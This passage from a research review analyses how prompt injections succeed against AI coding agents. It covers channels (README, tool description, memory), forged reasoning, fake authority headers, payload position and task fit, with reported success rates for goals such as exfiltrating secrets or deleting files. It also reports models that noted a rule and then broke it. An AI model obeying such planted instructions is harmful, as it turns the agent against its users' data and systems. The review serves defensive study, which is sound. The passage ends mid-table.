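So lower productivity probably explains only part of the drop. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the completion figures are unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the completion rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 in the same setting is 64.3%. Claude Code completed none of its tasks in 610 runs, which suggests either that the automatic check failed or that the agent often got stuck. If it got stuck, its low attack success rate is weaker evidence of resistance to prompt injection than it appears.

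The harness also had large effects in other tests described earlier, including AIShellJack, Bagmar and Saraf's package tests, and the two-part tool attack by Xie, Luo and colleagues.

IssueTrojanBench is the exception, because each model had the same success rate in both harnesses it was tested in. This may be because the issue supplied the agent's task, so the model had reason to follow it regardless of the harness. In the other tests, the result depended more on which files the agent opened, which tools it called and which programs it ran, all of which a harness influences through its system prompt and tools. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Testing it would require changing one part of a harness at a time, for instance by giving Codex OpenCode's system prompt.

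### Approval settings

These comparisons don't show how much approval prompts help, because Zhu and colleagues let the agents perform every operation without asking, as in AIShellJack. They left other permission modes to future work.

In a comment quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic says that attacks succeed about 0% of the time when Opus 5's own resistance is combined with prompt injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. That figure is for all three defenses together, so it doesn't show how much Auto Mode contributes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 alone stops all but 0.2% of single attempts, which leaves very few for the other two defenses to stop.

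A more informative experiment would use an attack that fools the model fairly often and run it in one harness with approvals on, with approvals off and in Auto Mode. It would also have to include the person who answers the approval prompts.

### How the user words the request

How a developer phrases a request also affects the outcome, though much less than what they ask for. Zhu and colleagues at Zhejiang University collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots of coding agents on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu. They removed short, repeated and non-English prompts and grouped the remaining 635 into 15 styles. For the main experiment, they chose three styles and had a language model rewrite each plain request in those styles without changing the task. The table gives the results for Codex with GPT-5.4, with about 480 runs per style.

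| Style of request | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Task completed | Task completed and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.8% | 12.7% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% | 58.0% | 41.5% |
| Very short and indirect | 20.5% | 10.6% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% | 61.4% | 41.8% |

The highest and lowest attack success rates are only six points apart, compared with 37 points between asking the agent to run tests and asking it to fix a bug. After adjusting for the task and for any skills or rules, Zhu and colleagues found that very short requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). The other two styles didn't differ clearly from the plain request.

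Even the result for short requests is weak evidence. The researchers compared three styles with the plain one, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. They had also picked those styles because the styles stood out in a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark, and differences chosen that way tend to shrink when measured again. The largest reduction fell from 10.6 points in the preliminary experiment to 5.3 in the main one, and the apparent increase from typing errors fell from 7.3 points to 0.7.

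Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for the effect of short requests. Their data better support the explanation that the agent does less work and often stops before running the malicious code. They also suggest that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the planted files, but it read the planted file about as often as it did with a plain request, raised slightly fewer alerts and completed fewer tasks. In one repository, for example, it made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after a plain request, but made 37 calls and ran two test commands after a short one. The agent reached the tests containing the payload only in the longer session.

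Shorter prompts are therefore a poor defense. They barely change the last column of the table, because the user loses about as much finished work as they gain in safety.

Typing errors in the request may matter in a different way. In one project, an agent given the plain request read a build file, recognized the data-stealing code and removed it. Given the same request with typing errors, the agent read the same file, decided that the problem was a missing Java installation, and ran the build with the malicious code still in it. This is a single pair of runs, but requests with typing errors had the highest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all four combinations of harness and model. Most of the gaps were only one or two percentage points, and each rate was based on about 160 runs.

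## How models rank the sources of text

Authority may partly explain why some channels work better than others. Developers train models to obey some roles over others, so a payload should be more effective when the harness puts it in a higher role. A hostile tool description would then succeed more often than a hostile README, because tool definitions come with the system's instructions, while a README arrives as a tool result. But role can't explain why GPT-5.4 follows instructions in a README more often than those in a data file, since both arrive in the same role. Some researchers argue that models also infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

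### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranked system messages highest, then user messages, then tool results, which were treated as untrusted input. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule formally. (This is a different Guo from the author of the placement study.) Take the roles in order, starting with the highest. Let B(0) be the set of all possible responses, and C(i) the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow. Then:

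B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if at least one response is in both sets

B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

Instructions from a lower role can narrow the model's choice of responses but can't override instructions from a higher role. If a developer asks for valid JSON and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the page's instruction.

The rule is less useful against a typical injection into a coding agent. Suppose the user asks for a bug fix, and a README contains an instruction to also save a list of the project's files. The two instructions don't conflict, so the rule, read literally, has the agent follow both.

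*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) closes this gap by counting any action outside the scope that higher roles authorized as a conflict. But the model then has to judge what the user's request covers. In the paper's example, a stranger's email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only data. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the same question becomes part of the task, though it still arrives as a tool result. The model can use the role to decide how much weight to give an instruction, but not to decide whether a piece of text is an instruction.

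### How the training works

OpenAI's IH-Challenge is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In outline:

1. The researchers prepare a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacker model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the trained model disobey. It can try out a limited number of drafts on the current version of that model.
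3. The trained model answers the resulting conversation several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model toward the answers that passed.

The attacker itself doesn't learn, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

A model could score well by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model refused far more harmless requests.

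They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and compared it with the original.

| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 hierarchy tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against paid human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

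The internal prompt injection test is the most relevant to agents. The training tasks involved things like banned words, secret PINs and output formats, and the researchers describe the model's better resistance to injections as a side effect. This is good causal evidence for the authority explanation, because the same model obeyed fewer instructions in tool results after it practiced ranking instructions.

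However, the model was also trained on many hostile messages, so it may partly have learned to recognize attacks. The 100% figure also comes from a fixed set of attacks. When Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success on the hierarchy tasks gradually rose. The human attackers still broke 11.7% of their tasks, though they made an average of 52 attempts per task, up from 33 against the original model.

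### What current methods leave out

Most of IH-Challenge's tasks constrain the response, but an injection usually gives the agent a new goal. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), training sets have included too few conflicts between two goals, and adding them makes models follow the hierarchy significantly better in realistic use.

Other methods leave out tool text. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how instructions relate before answering, but only with system and user messages. Some researchers do train models directly to ignore instructions embedded in data, as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes. But such training can teach the wrong lesson. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models learned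 to rely on a text's position instead of its role.

Tests of the hierarchy have a similar gap. *IH-Benchmark* points out that IHEval, a widely used test, supplies tool calls and their results in advance. A good score shows that a model can rank prewritten text, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it chooses its own files and commands.

There are also far fewer roles than channels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published rules for its models have five fixed levels of authority, while a coding agent gets guidance from system prompts, skills and tool definitions that deserve different amounts of trust. READMEs, source files, web pages and command output usually share the role of tool result, so a model that ranked text purely by role would rank them equally.

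### Testing the authority explanation

In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed a payload in a tool description or the user's prompt far more often than the same payload in a file, as expected if authority matters. Excluding the web-page goal, the payload succeeded 89% of the time from the user's prompt, close to the 94% for the tool description and far above the rate for any project file. The small gap between the tool description and the prompt comes almost entirely from one goal, redefining a command, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 ranks the system above the user.

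If authority were the whole explanation, files that arrive through the same kind of tool call should also work equally well. They didn't. For the SQL injection goal, the gap in success rates between the README and code files, which arrive in the same role, was almost four times the gap between the tool description and the README:

Tool description and README: 97 − 79 = 18 points

README and code files: 79 − 11 = 68 points

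The payload that asks the agent to copy the account file shows the opposite pattern. It always succeeded from the tool description but rarely from any file. GPT-5.4 may require more authority for actions that don't look like ordinary project work, so the role would matter most for the most suspicious requests.

Differences within one role also appear outside source code. In Guo and colleagues' workflow tests, GPT-5.4 read a GitHub review comment, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket, all through tools. A payload telling it to spread a phishing notice succeeded 23% of the time from GitHub, 17% from Slack, 9% from Confluence and never from Jira. With about 30 runs for each, only the difference between GitHub and Jira is clearly more than chance. Fu and colleagues also found a large gap between documents and live replies in their debugging tests, though the payload's wording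 may have contributed to it.

In the two-part tool attack by Xie, Luo and colleagues, the harmful command worked better in a tool's result than in its description, although models are expected to rank the result lower. The description had prepared the agent to expect instructions in the result, so the command's success there didn't depend on the lower-ranked source alone.

The most direct test would keep a payload and its surroundings fixed and change only the role. In RoguePilot, GitHub's software changed the role by turning an issue into the user's prompt, but there was no comparison. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies that swapped instructions between roles and often found the model's output unchanged. Nobody seems to have published this test for a current coding agent.

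Role does seem to help when an instruction from a higher role explicitly forbids the action. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted notes in agents' stored memory with instructions to delete files. The agents often obeyed when the system prompt didn't prohibit deletion, but rarely when it did. In one set of 7,500 trials with the prohibition, 1.76% ended in a deletion command. This fits the formal rule, because the note now conflicts with a higher-role instruction instead of only adding a task. A developer could therefore gain some protection by stating what the agent must not do, although Leong also found that prompt-based defenses worked only on some models and that attackers could get around them.

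### Judging the speaker by style

Ye and colleagues propose that models infer who is speaking mainly from style and wording, even when the role markers indicate a different source. They call this role confusion. In their view, a command on a web page hijacks an agent because it sounds like the user, and the label that identifies it as a tool result has too little effect.

They measured this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool result. Since the text was identical, a probe could learn only how the markers change the model's internal state. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability for the user role is the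 token's "Userness".

In another experiment, text that real users had written was labeled as a tool result. Across four open models, its Userness (the probability for the user role) stayed between 76% and 88%, while the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the role markers determined how the models represent the text, Userness should have dropped to nearly zero.

A probe only reads the model's state, so this doesn't yet show that style affects what the model does. To test that, the researchers had to change the text and observe the result.

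#### Experiments that changed the text

In one experiment, six OpenAI models from 2025 had to summarize a web page while they had access to a shell and a file of secrets. The page contained an instruction to send the file to an outside server. Five of the models complied in 0% to 2% of runs, and the sixth complied in 26%. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, concluding that the transfer was allowed, all six complied in 56% to 70% of runs.

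This comparison adds both an argument and a style, so either could have caused the increase. Two other experiments, which used harmful requests in an ordinary chat, help to separate their effects. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forged reasoning in normal language while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style but replaced the argument with an absurd one, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, success barely changed, at 60% compared with 63%.

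The style of the text therefore mattered far more than the quality of its argument. But the rewriting experiment measured the drop from 61% to 10% with text in a user message, not in a README or issue. The researchers also expect further training to teach models to spot this forgery.

Leong's tests provide similar evidence from stored memory. When a note carried a fake header claiming high authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the deletion command every time. Without the header, they issued it 0%, 36% and 62% of the time, respectively. In another of Leong's tests, all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority, so an attacker doesn't always need to imitate a trusted speaker.

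Tests by Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for GPT-5.4 too. Text that imitated a user message succeeded against the model, whereas fixed templates in the same places always failed.

#### Correlations inside the model

Ye and colleagues also put the same command inside 212 framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attacks on an agent, and 2% succeeded when the command's Userness was lowest, compared with 70% when it was highest. Userness predicted success even among framings that claimed the same role.

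The researchers varied the framings but couldn't set Userness directly. A framing that sounds more like the user may also be clearer or more urgent, and those qualities could raise both Userness and success.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the company Operant AI, tested a related measure on newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model, compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs, and scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

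| What the method measures | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Resemblance to a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Successful attacks looked more like system messages inside the model and drew more attention away from the user's task, while failed ones were easier to recognize as injections. This is consistent with role confusion, but it is only a correlation, and the difference was small on Gemma. The resemblance here is to the system role, whereas Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to the user.

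### Whether style can explain the README gap

GPT-5.4 doesn't decide what to obey from wording alone. When Guo and colleagues gave it the same instruction to write a discriminatory function, it complied every time the instruction was in the user's prompt and never when it was in a README. This result counts against *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which argues that standard models have to infer from wording alone what to obey. Ye and colleagues similarly write that to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one." That isn't fully true of GPT-5.4, though wording may dominate in the four open models they probed.

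The README's advantage over data files is also evidence against the style explanation. The payload for each goal was the same in every file, so the payload's own style can't have caused the difference.

The surrounding text might have affected how the model treated the payload. In the test with 212 framings, the Userness of the same command varied with the words around it. An instruction in a README often follows other instructions, while in a table of temperatures it follows rows of numbers. The model might therefore treat the payload as coming from someone entitled to give instructions in the README, but as stray text in the table.

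This is a guess, but researchers could test it on an open model by placing the same payload in both files and comparing its Userness in each. If the scores were the same, the surroundings would have to affect compliance in some other way. If they differed, researchers could then make the data file read more like a guide, without changing its name or location, and see whether compliance rose.

Guo and colleagues use "trust" in the name "trust region effect" only to describe behavior, and they measured nothing inside the model, so the question remains open despite the name.

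### Editing the model's internal state

A probe can show that a model's internal state encodes a text's role, but the model might not use that information. Researchers can check by changing the internal state during a run and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) probed open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarize. The probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when formatting cues such as quotation marks were misleading. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

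The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for instructions and for data. This gives a direction along which they could push the state toward "data" while an agent was under attack. In simple constructed tests, pushing a Qwen model in this direction cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. In more realistic multistep tasks with Slack messages, it did almost nothing. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

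| Edit to the internal state | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Along the instruction–data direction | 31.6% |
| Along a random direction | 32.1% |
| Along a direction learned from successful and failed Slack attacks | 19.5% |

So Llama could represent the difference between instructions and data, but changing that representation didn't protect it in the Slack tasks. The edit that helped used a direction based on the outcomes of earlier attacks, and that direction could reflect many things besides the text's role.

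Another of their experiments produced results that look stronger, but it can't isolate the effect of role, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They took a request for a weather tool and a request for a calculator, and copied only the part of the internal state that lay along the instruction–data direction from one to the other. In the later layers of a Qwen model, this switched the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Both prompts were genuine user requests, so they didn't differ in role, and the direction must therefore also carry information about which tool to use.

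Effective edits also transferred poorly between channels. An edit learned from ordinary tool outputs cut successful attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack or stored memory. An edit learned from memory attacks reduced memory attacks but had little effect on those through tool outputs. These small models don't seem to have a single internal trust setting that one edit can lower for every channel. But the attacks in each channel may have differed in wording and task, so the result doesn't prove that the models process each channel differently.

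Leong found even less effect. Probes identified the source of a text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy in four open models, but in 1,895 trials, editing the internal state along the directions the probes used never changed whether the model mentioned the deletion tool. The probes were already nearly perfect at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so they were probably detecting the role markers. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. The paper has a single author, and its current version withdraws several of the original's main claims, but it illustrates why a high probe score isn't evidence that a model understands whom to obey.

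### Failures after the model has identified the source

The role-confusion explanation is that a model obeys an injection because it mistakes who is speaking, but some failures happen even when the model ranks the instructions correctly. Kariyappa and Suh divided violations of the hierarchy into three stages: a model can overlook a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly in its reasoning and then give a response that violates the higher-ranked one.

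In tests of conflicts between system and user messages, the most common failure depended on the model and the task. When the conflict was over a safety rule, Qwen3.6 usually failed by ranking the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually ranked them correctly but then broke the rule. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in a description of its instructions. This breakdown of failures is approximate because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached its answer.

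Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which a probe detected that a small Qwen model had read an injection. In 47% of those cases, the model explicitly recognized the risk but still took an action that didn't defend against it.

If a model can recognize a conflict but still gets the response wrong, a separate check may help. Kariyappa and Suh tested two such checks, in which models either looked for conflicts in the input or reviewed their own drafts. For GPT-5.3, the better check removed 86% of violations under fixed attacks, but only 45% when the attacker adapted to it.

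### Labeling sources inside the model

Some researchers want to change the model itself so that information about where text came from can't get lost. *ASIDE* (2025) reports that in ordinary models, the distinction between instructions and data takes several layers to become clear, and it may then fade. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the internal difference between instruction text and user text at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it was largest at layer 8 and then declined toward the output. That study compared different collections of text, so part of the difference could be due to style.

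ASIDE builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model's representation of each token, which makes the two easy to tell apart from the first layers onward. *Origin Is All You Need* also limits how strongly text from one source can influence the processing of text from another. The application supplies the source labels in that design, so an attacker can't change them by imitating a user.

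Neither approach alone would remove the difference in how models treat a README and a data file. The agent opens both, so a harness that labels text by how it arrived would give them the same label. To treat them differently, someone would have to decide in advance how much authority a README should have, but the right amount depends on the user's request.

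## Task fit, position and length

GPT-5.4 receives a README and a data file in the same role, so the role's priority can't explain why it follows injected instructions in one more often than in the other. The difference may depend on how well the request fits the file or the user's task, where the payload sits in the text, or how much other material surrounds it.

### Fit with the file and with the task

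An injected request can fit the file it appears in, as a setup step fits a README, or it can resemble part of the user's task, wherever the agent finds it. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, an instruction to save a list of the project's files did both, since the user had already asked the agent to list them.

The README had a large advantage in those tests only for the file list and the SQL injection function. This may be evidence for fit, but a fixed level of trust in each file could produce much the same pattern. If a model almost never deletes an account file, trusting the README a little more won't visibly change how often it does.

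Odds (successes divided by failures) allow a fairer comparison, because extra trust could multiply the odds by a similar amount for every goal and still barely change a rate near zero. The README's odds divided by those of code files are:

File list: (86/14) / (19/81) = 26

SQL injection: (79/21) / (11/89) = 30

Copying the account file: (17/83) / (2/98) = 10

The third ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of successes, but all three are in the same direction. The discriminatory function is an exception. It succeeded in 10% of code-file runs, so a README that multiplied the odds by ten would have raised the rate to 53%, but GPT-5.4 never wrote the function on the README's instruction in what were probably about 30 runs. A single level of trust for each file therefore can't explain the results for every goal. Fit with the file doesn't easily explain this result either, since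 the SQL injection function did best in the README.

There is better evidence that resemblance to the user's task matters. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared payloads with unrelated goals to payloads that kept most of a correct answer but made it wrong or harmful. In their example, the user wants a workshop announcement. An unrelated payload asks the assistant to print a single word instead, while a related one asks it to move the starting time by an hour.

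Researchers tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets, with three attempts per case. Payloads designed to produce an incorrect answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than payloads unrelated to the user's task, depending on the model. Payloads designed to produce a harmful answer succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often than unrelated ones. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 3.2% for unrelated goals, 36.7% for incorrect answers and 18.4% for harmful ones. In tests of agents that used tools, every model was also more vulnerable to related goals than to unrelated ones.

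The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fit, because a language model wrote the related payloads for each task using a correct answer as a guide, whereas the unrelated goals were fixed. Changing one detail of an answer may also be easier to induce than an entirely different response. Still, the result for Meta-SecAlign-70B suggests that a model can learn to reject off-topic requests without learning to reject injections in general.

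*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) also reported that most models of the time resisted injected instructions better when they were unrelated to the user's question.

Evidence from agents is less direct. *INFUSE* tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, and GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks. In its logs, GPT-5 often seemed to treat a planted instruction as a prerequisite for the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives matched examples in which the attacker wants the same action but presents it differently. In one, the model calls the attacker's tool because it mistakes the call for a check it has to make first. These examples illustrate how fit could work, but not how often it does.

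The type of task is a poor guide to how well an injection will fit. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 47.9% of the time in a task about setting up dependencies and 8.8% in one about managing them. The rates were 51.6% for technical writing and 9.8% for documentation. The ten bug-fixing tasks all had fairly low rates, from 6.9% to 14.8%. But each task had its own files and a somewhat different set of attacks and models, so the request may explain only part of these differences.

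An injection's location also mattered in tests of web agents. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on a networking site came from the About section of a profile. Across three open models, success rose from 52% to 59% when the user's prompt pointed the agent to that section, and generally fell when the prompt pointed elsewhere. Injections in the About section may work better because it is full of prose that the agent has to interpret, but the agent may also read it more often than the other sections.

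### How to separate fit from authority

A setup instruction should work better in a README than in a data file, both because it fits there and because the model may trust READMEs more. To separate the effects of fit and authority, researchers could also test a request that suits the data file better, such as an instruction on how to round a column of figures. This request should work better in the data file if fit matters more, and in the README if authority matters more. Researchers could plant both kinds of request in both files, choosing requests that do about equal harm and keeping the role the same.

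A further experiment could hold the payload, file and role fixed and change only the user's request. The payload could be an instruction to save a list of the project's files. One user would ask for an overview of the project's structure, and another would ask for a repair to a single function. If task fit matters, the agent should comply more often in the first case, whereas if only authority matters, compliance should not differ, because the payload's source is the same. Repeating both cases with the payload in a user message would measure the effect of role.

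The comparison of user tasks by Zhu and colleagues can't settle this, because the kind of file changed along with the task.

The experiment would need more runs than most studies have used for a single combination of file and goal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%, researchers would need about 80 delivered payloads in each condition. Guo and colleagues delivered about 30 through the README for each goal.

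### Position within a file

Models may give more weight to recent text, a tendency called recency. A payload at the end of a file is closer to the model's next output than one at the start. Guo and colleagues placed the same payload at the start, middle and end of each source and measured the conditional attack success rate.

| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
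| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Office, banking and travel | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The paper concludes that the end is consistently the most effective position for an injection. This is true of the table, but the coding result is weak evidence that later injections work better, because the end beat the start by only 0.4 points and the middle was slightly worse than both.

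They give no confidence intervals for these rates. Judging by the intervals they published for similar coding tasks, each position probably had around 500 delivered payloads, so the difference between start and end is uncertain by about four points either way. That rules out an 11.7-point gap like the one in the office, banking and travel tasks, but not quite the same proportional effect, since a 30% increase on 12.6% would be just under four points. The workflow difference is about seven successes and could be chance.

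The large effect was also measured on a different model. GPT-4o may be more sensitive to position than GPT-5.4, or position may matter more when the agent reads emails and web pages than when it reads code. The table can't separate these explanations. The 2023 study supports the first, because its weaker models were most vulnerable to injections at the end, while position mattered less for its more robust ones.

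In another coding test, the effect of position depended on the payload's format. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-120b in OpenCode. The user asked the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase, and the payload told it to run a script. They placed the payload at different positions in the READMEs of ten repositories and reported compliance among runs in which the agent opened the file.

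| Payload | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Instruction that imitates the model's chat format | 6% | 7% | 20% |

The plain payload did worst at the end of the README, where a recency effect would have helped it most. Day and colleagues suggest that by then the model has read enough of the README to treat everything in it as description. The imitation did best at the end, and the model's reasoning referred to it as system instructions. This fits the role-confusion explanation, though a break in format may also look more convincing when no ordinary text follows it.

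The exact rates deserve caution because, in another experiment on the same ten repositories, a README payload succeeded in 25.7% of all sessions. Something besides position evidently differed between the two experiments.

An attack can also work better inside a document than at either end, which neither recency nor a preference for the start would predict. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested documents meant to plant false notes in a model's memory. In one measure, Kimi-K2.6 accepted the attack in 53% to 61% of cases when it was inside the document, but in only 6% when it was at the very beginning and 3% at the very end. GPT-5.5's rate ranged only from 3% to 8%. The documents carried markers identifying them as untrusted, so an attack at the edge may have stood out more, but the study didn't test that explanation.

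#### What research on long contexts adds

In research on ordinary tasks, models often use information at the start or end of a long context better than information in the middle, and this can affect instructions too. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) put a math problem in the middle of a long context, and several models often failed to solve it. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within four points of the accuracy they reached with the problem only at the end. Putting the second copy in the middle instead helped less, and one Qwen model stayed at 4% accuracy.

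A payload buried in a long session might therefore have less effect than the same payload in a recent tool result. But these models were supposed to solve the problem, whereas an agent is supposed to ignore the payload. A position that makes the payload easier to find could also make it easier to recognize as an attack.

There is no strong reason to expect one position to be best for payloads in every coding agent. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes position bias to training, where tasks that require a model to retrieve old information favor the start and tasks that require recent information favor the end. A review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the bias varies by model and context length, and can become marginal when a model answers from retrieved documents.

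### The order in which the agent reads

Agents tend to open a README early, which could explain some of its advantage over source and data files. Guo and colleagues tested whether reading order matters, using one workflow task in which GPT-5.4 reads from GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira. They wrote a version of the request for each of the 24 possible orders. Combining these with four places for the payload, five goals and three positions gave 1,440 runs.

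| When the agent read the payload's source | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

There is no steady trend, and the intervals overlap. The test makes a very large effect of reading order unlikely in this task. But so few attacks succeeded that, even with 1,440 runs, reading order could still change the success rate by half or even double it. Judging from the intervals, about 19 attacks succeeded when the agent read the source first and ten when it read it second.

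Across sources, success ranged from 1.4% in Jira to 6.9% in Slack, a wider spread than for reading order. But even the confidence intervals for these two sources overlap slightly, and the Jira rate appears to be based on only two successes. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that source matters more than reading order.

The test also used a workflow task, so it can't rule out an effect of reading order in coding. A direct test would have the agent read the README last in half the runs.

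Other studies give mixed results on timing. In *ToolHazard* (2026), payloads were more effective when the agent encountered them at an earlier step, but within a single tool result they were more effective in later fields. A model may be easier to redirect before it has produced a plan, and it may also give more weight to the end of the text it has just read. A study that measures only a payload's distance from the model's next output would not separate these two effects.

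*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 67% of the successful injections across 460 trials. That figure depends partly on how many trials put the payload in the first result. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, are no longer current. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tested agents that operate a graphical interface, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones.

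### Attention to the payload

Task fit and position might both work by changing how much attention the payload receives. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes the next one. *Attention Tracker* (2024) found that in successful attacks, attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one, and Gupta and Tembey found a similar shift in newer open models.

*IterInject* (2026) tested whether attention to the payload helps an attack succeed. In Qwen3.5-27B, successful payloads drew more attention than failed ones in the model's middle-to-late layers. Blocking attention to the payload in those layers stopped 32% of 28 successful attacks, compared with 14% when it was blocked in early layers and 11% in the last layers.

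These percentages correspond to nine, four and three attacks, so the differences between layers could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the attacks still worked under the most effective block. The experiment is modest evidence that attention contributes to success, but it doesn't show why a model would pay more attention to an instruction in a README than to the same one in a table.

### The length of the file and the context

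A payload might be less noticeable in a long file. Among the 15 files that came with the original coding tasks, Guo and colleagues found a weak tendency for attacks to succeed less often in longer files (Spearman correlation −0.34, p = 0.22). This correlation compares the files' ranks by length and by success rate. It would be −1 if every longer file had a lower success rate, and 0 if there were no tendency either way.

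With only 15 files, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.22. The data are compatible with a strong effect of length or with none. Reliably detecting a correlation of this size would take about 70 files. The sample also excludes the top-level README and TODO list, so it can't show whether length contributed to their high success rates.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, test the effect of length better, though on question answering rather than coding. They took 694 questions with short source texts that contained an injection, and expanded each text to about 4,000 words on the same topic. The table shows averages across five kinds of attack, with no defense.

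| Model | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

Surrounding a payload with much more text barely changed the average success rate, so extra text doesn't seem to weaken a payload in general. But it did weaken some defenses: when the prompt included a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 43% of the time with short texts and 81% with long ones. A coding agent accumulates far more text than this, and a warning in its system prompt might become less effective in the same way.

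### Repository layout

Day and colleagues also compared 100 open-source repositories, always placing the payload at the top of the main README. A language model scored each repository for modularity, meaning how far its code is split into many interacting parts. The table covers 1,261 sessions.

| Modularity | README opened | Compliance after opening | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
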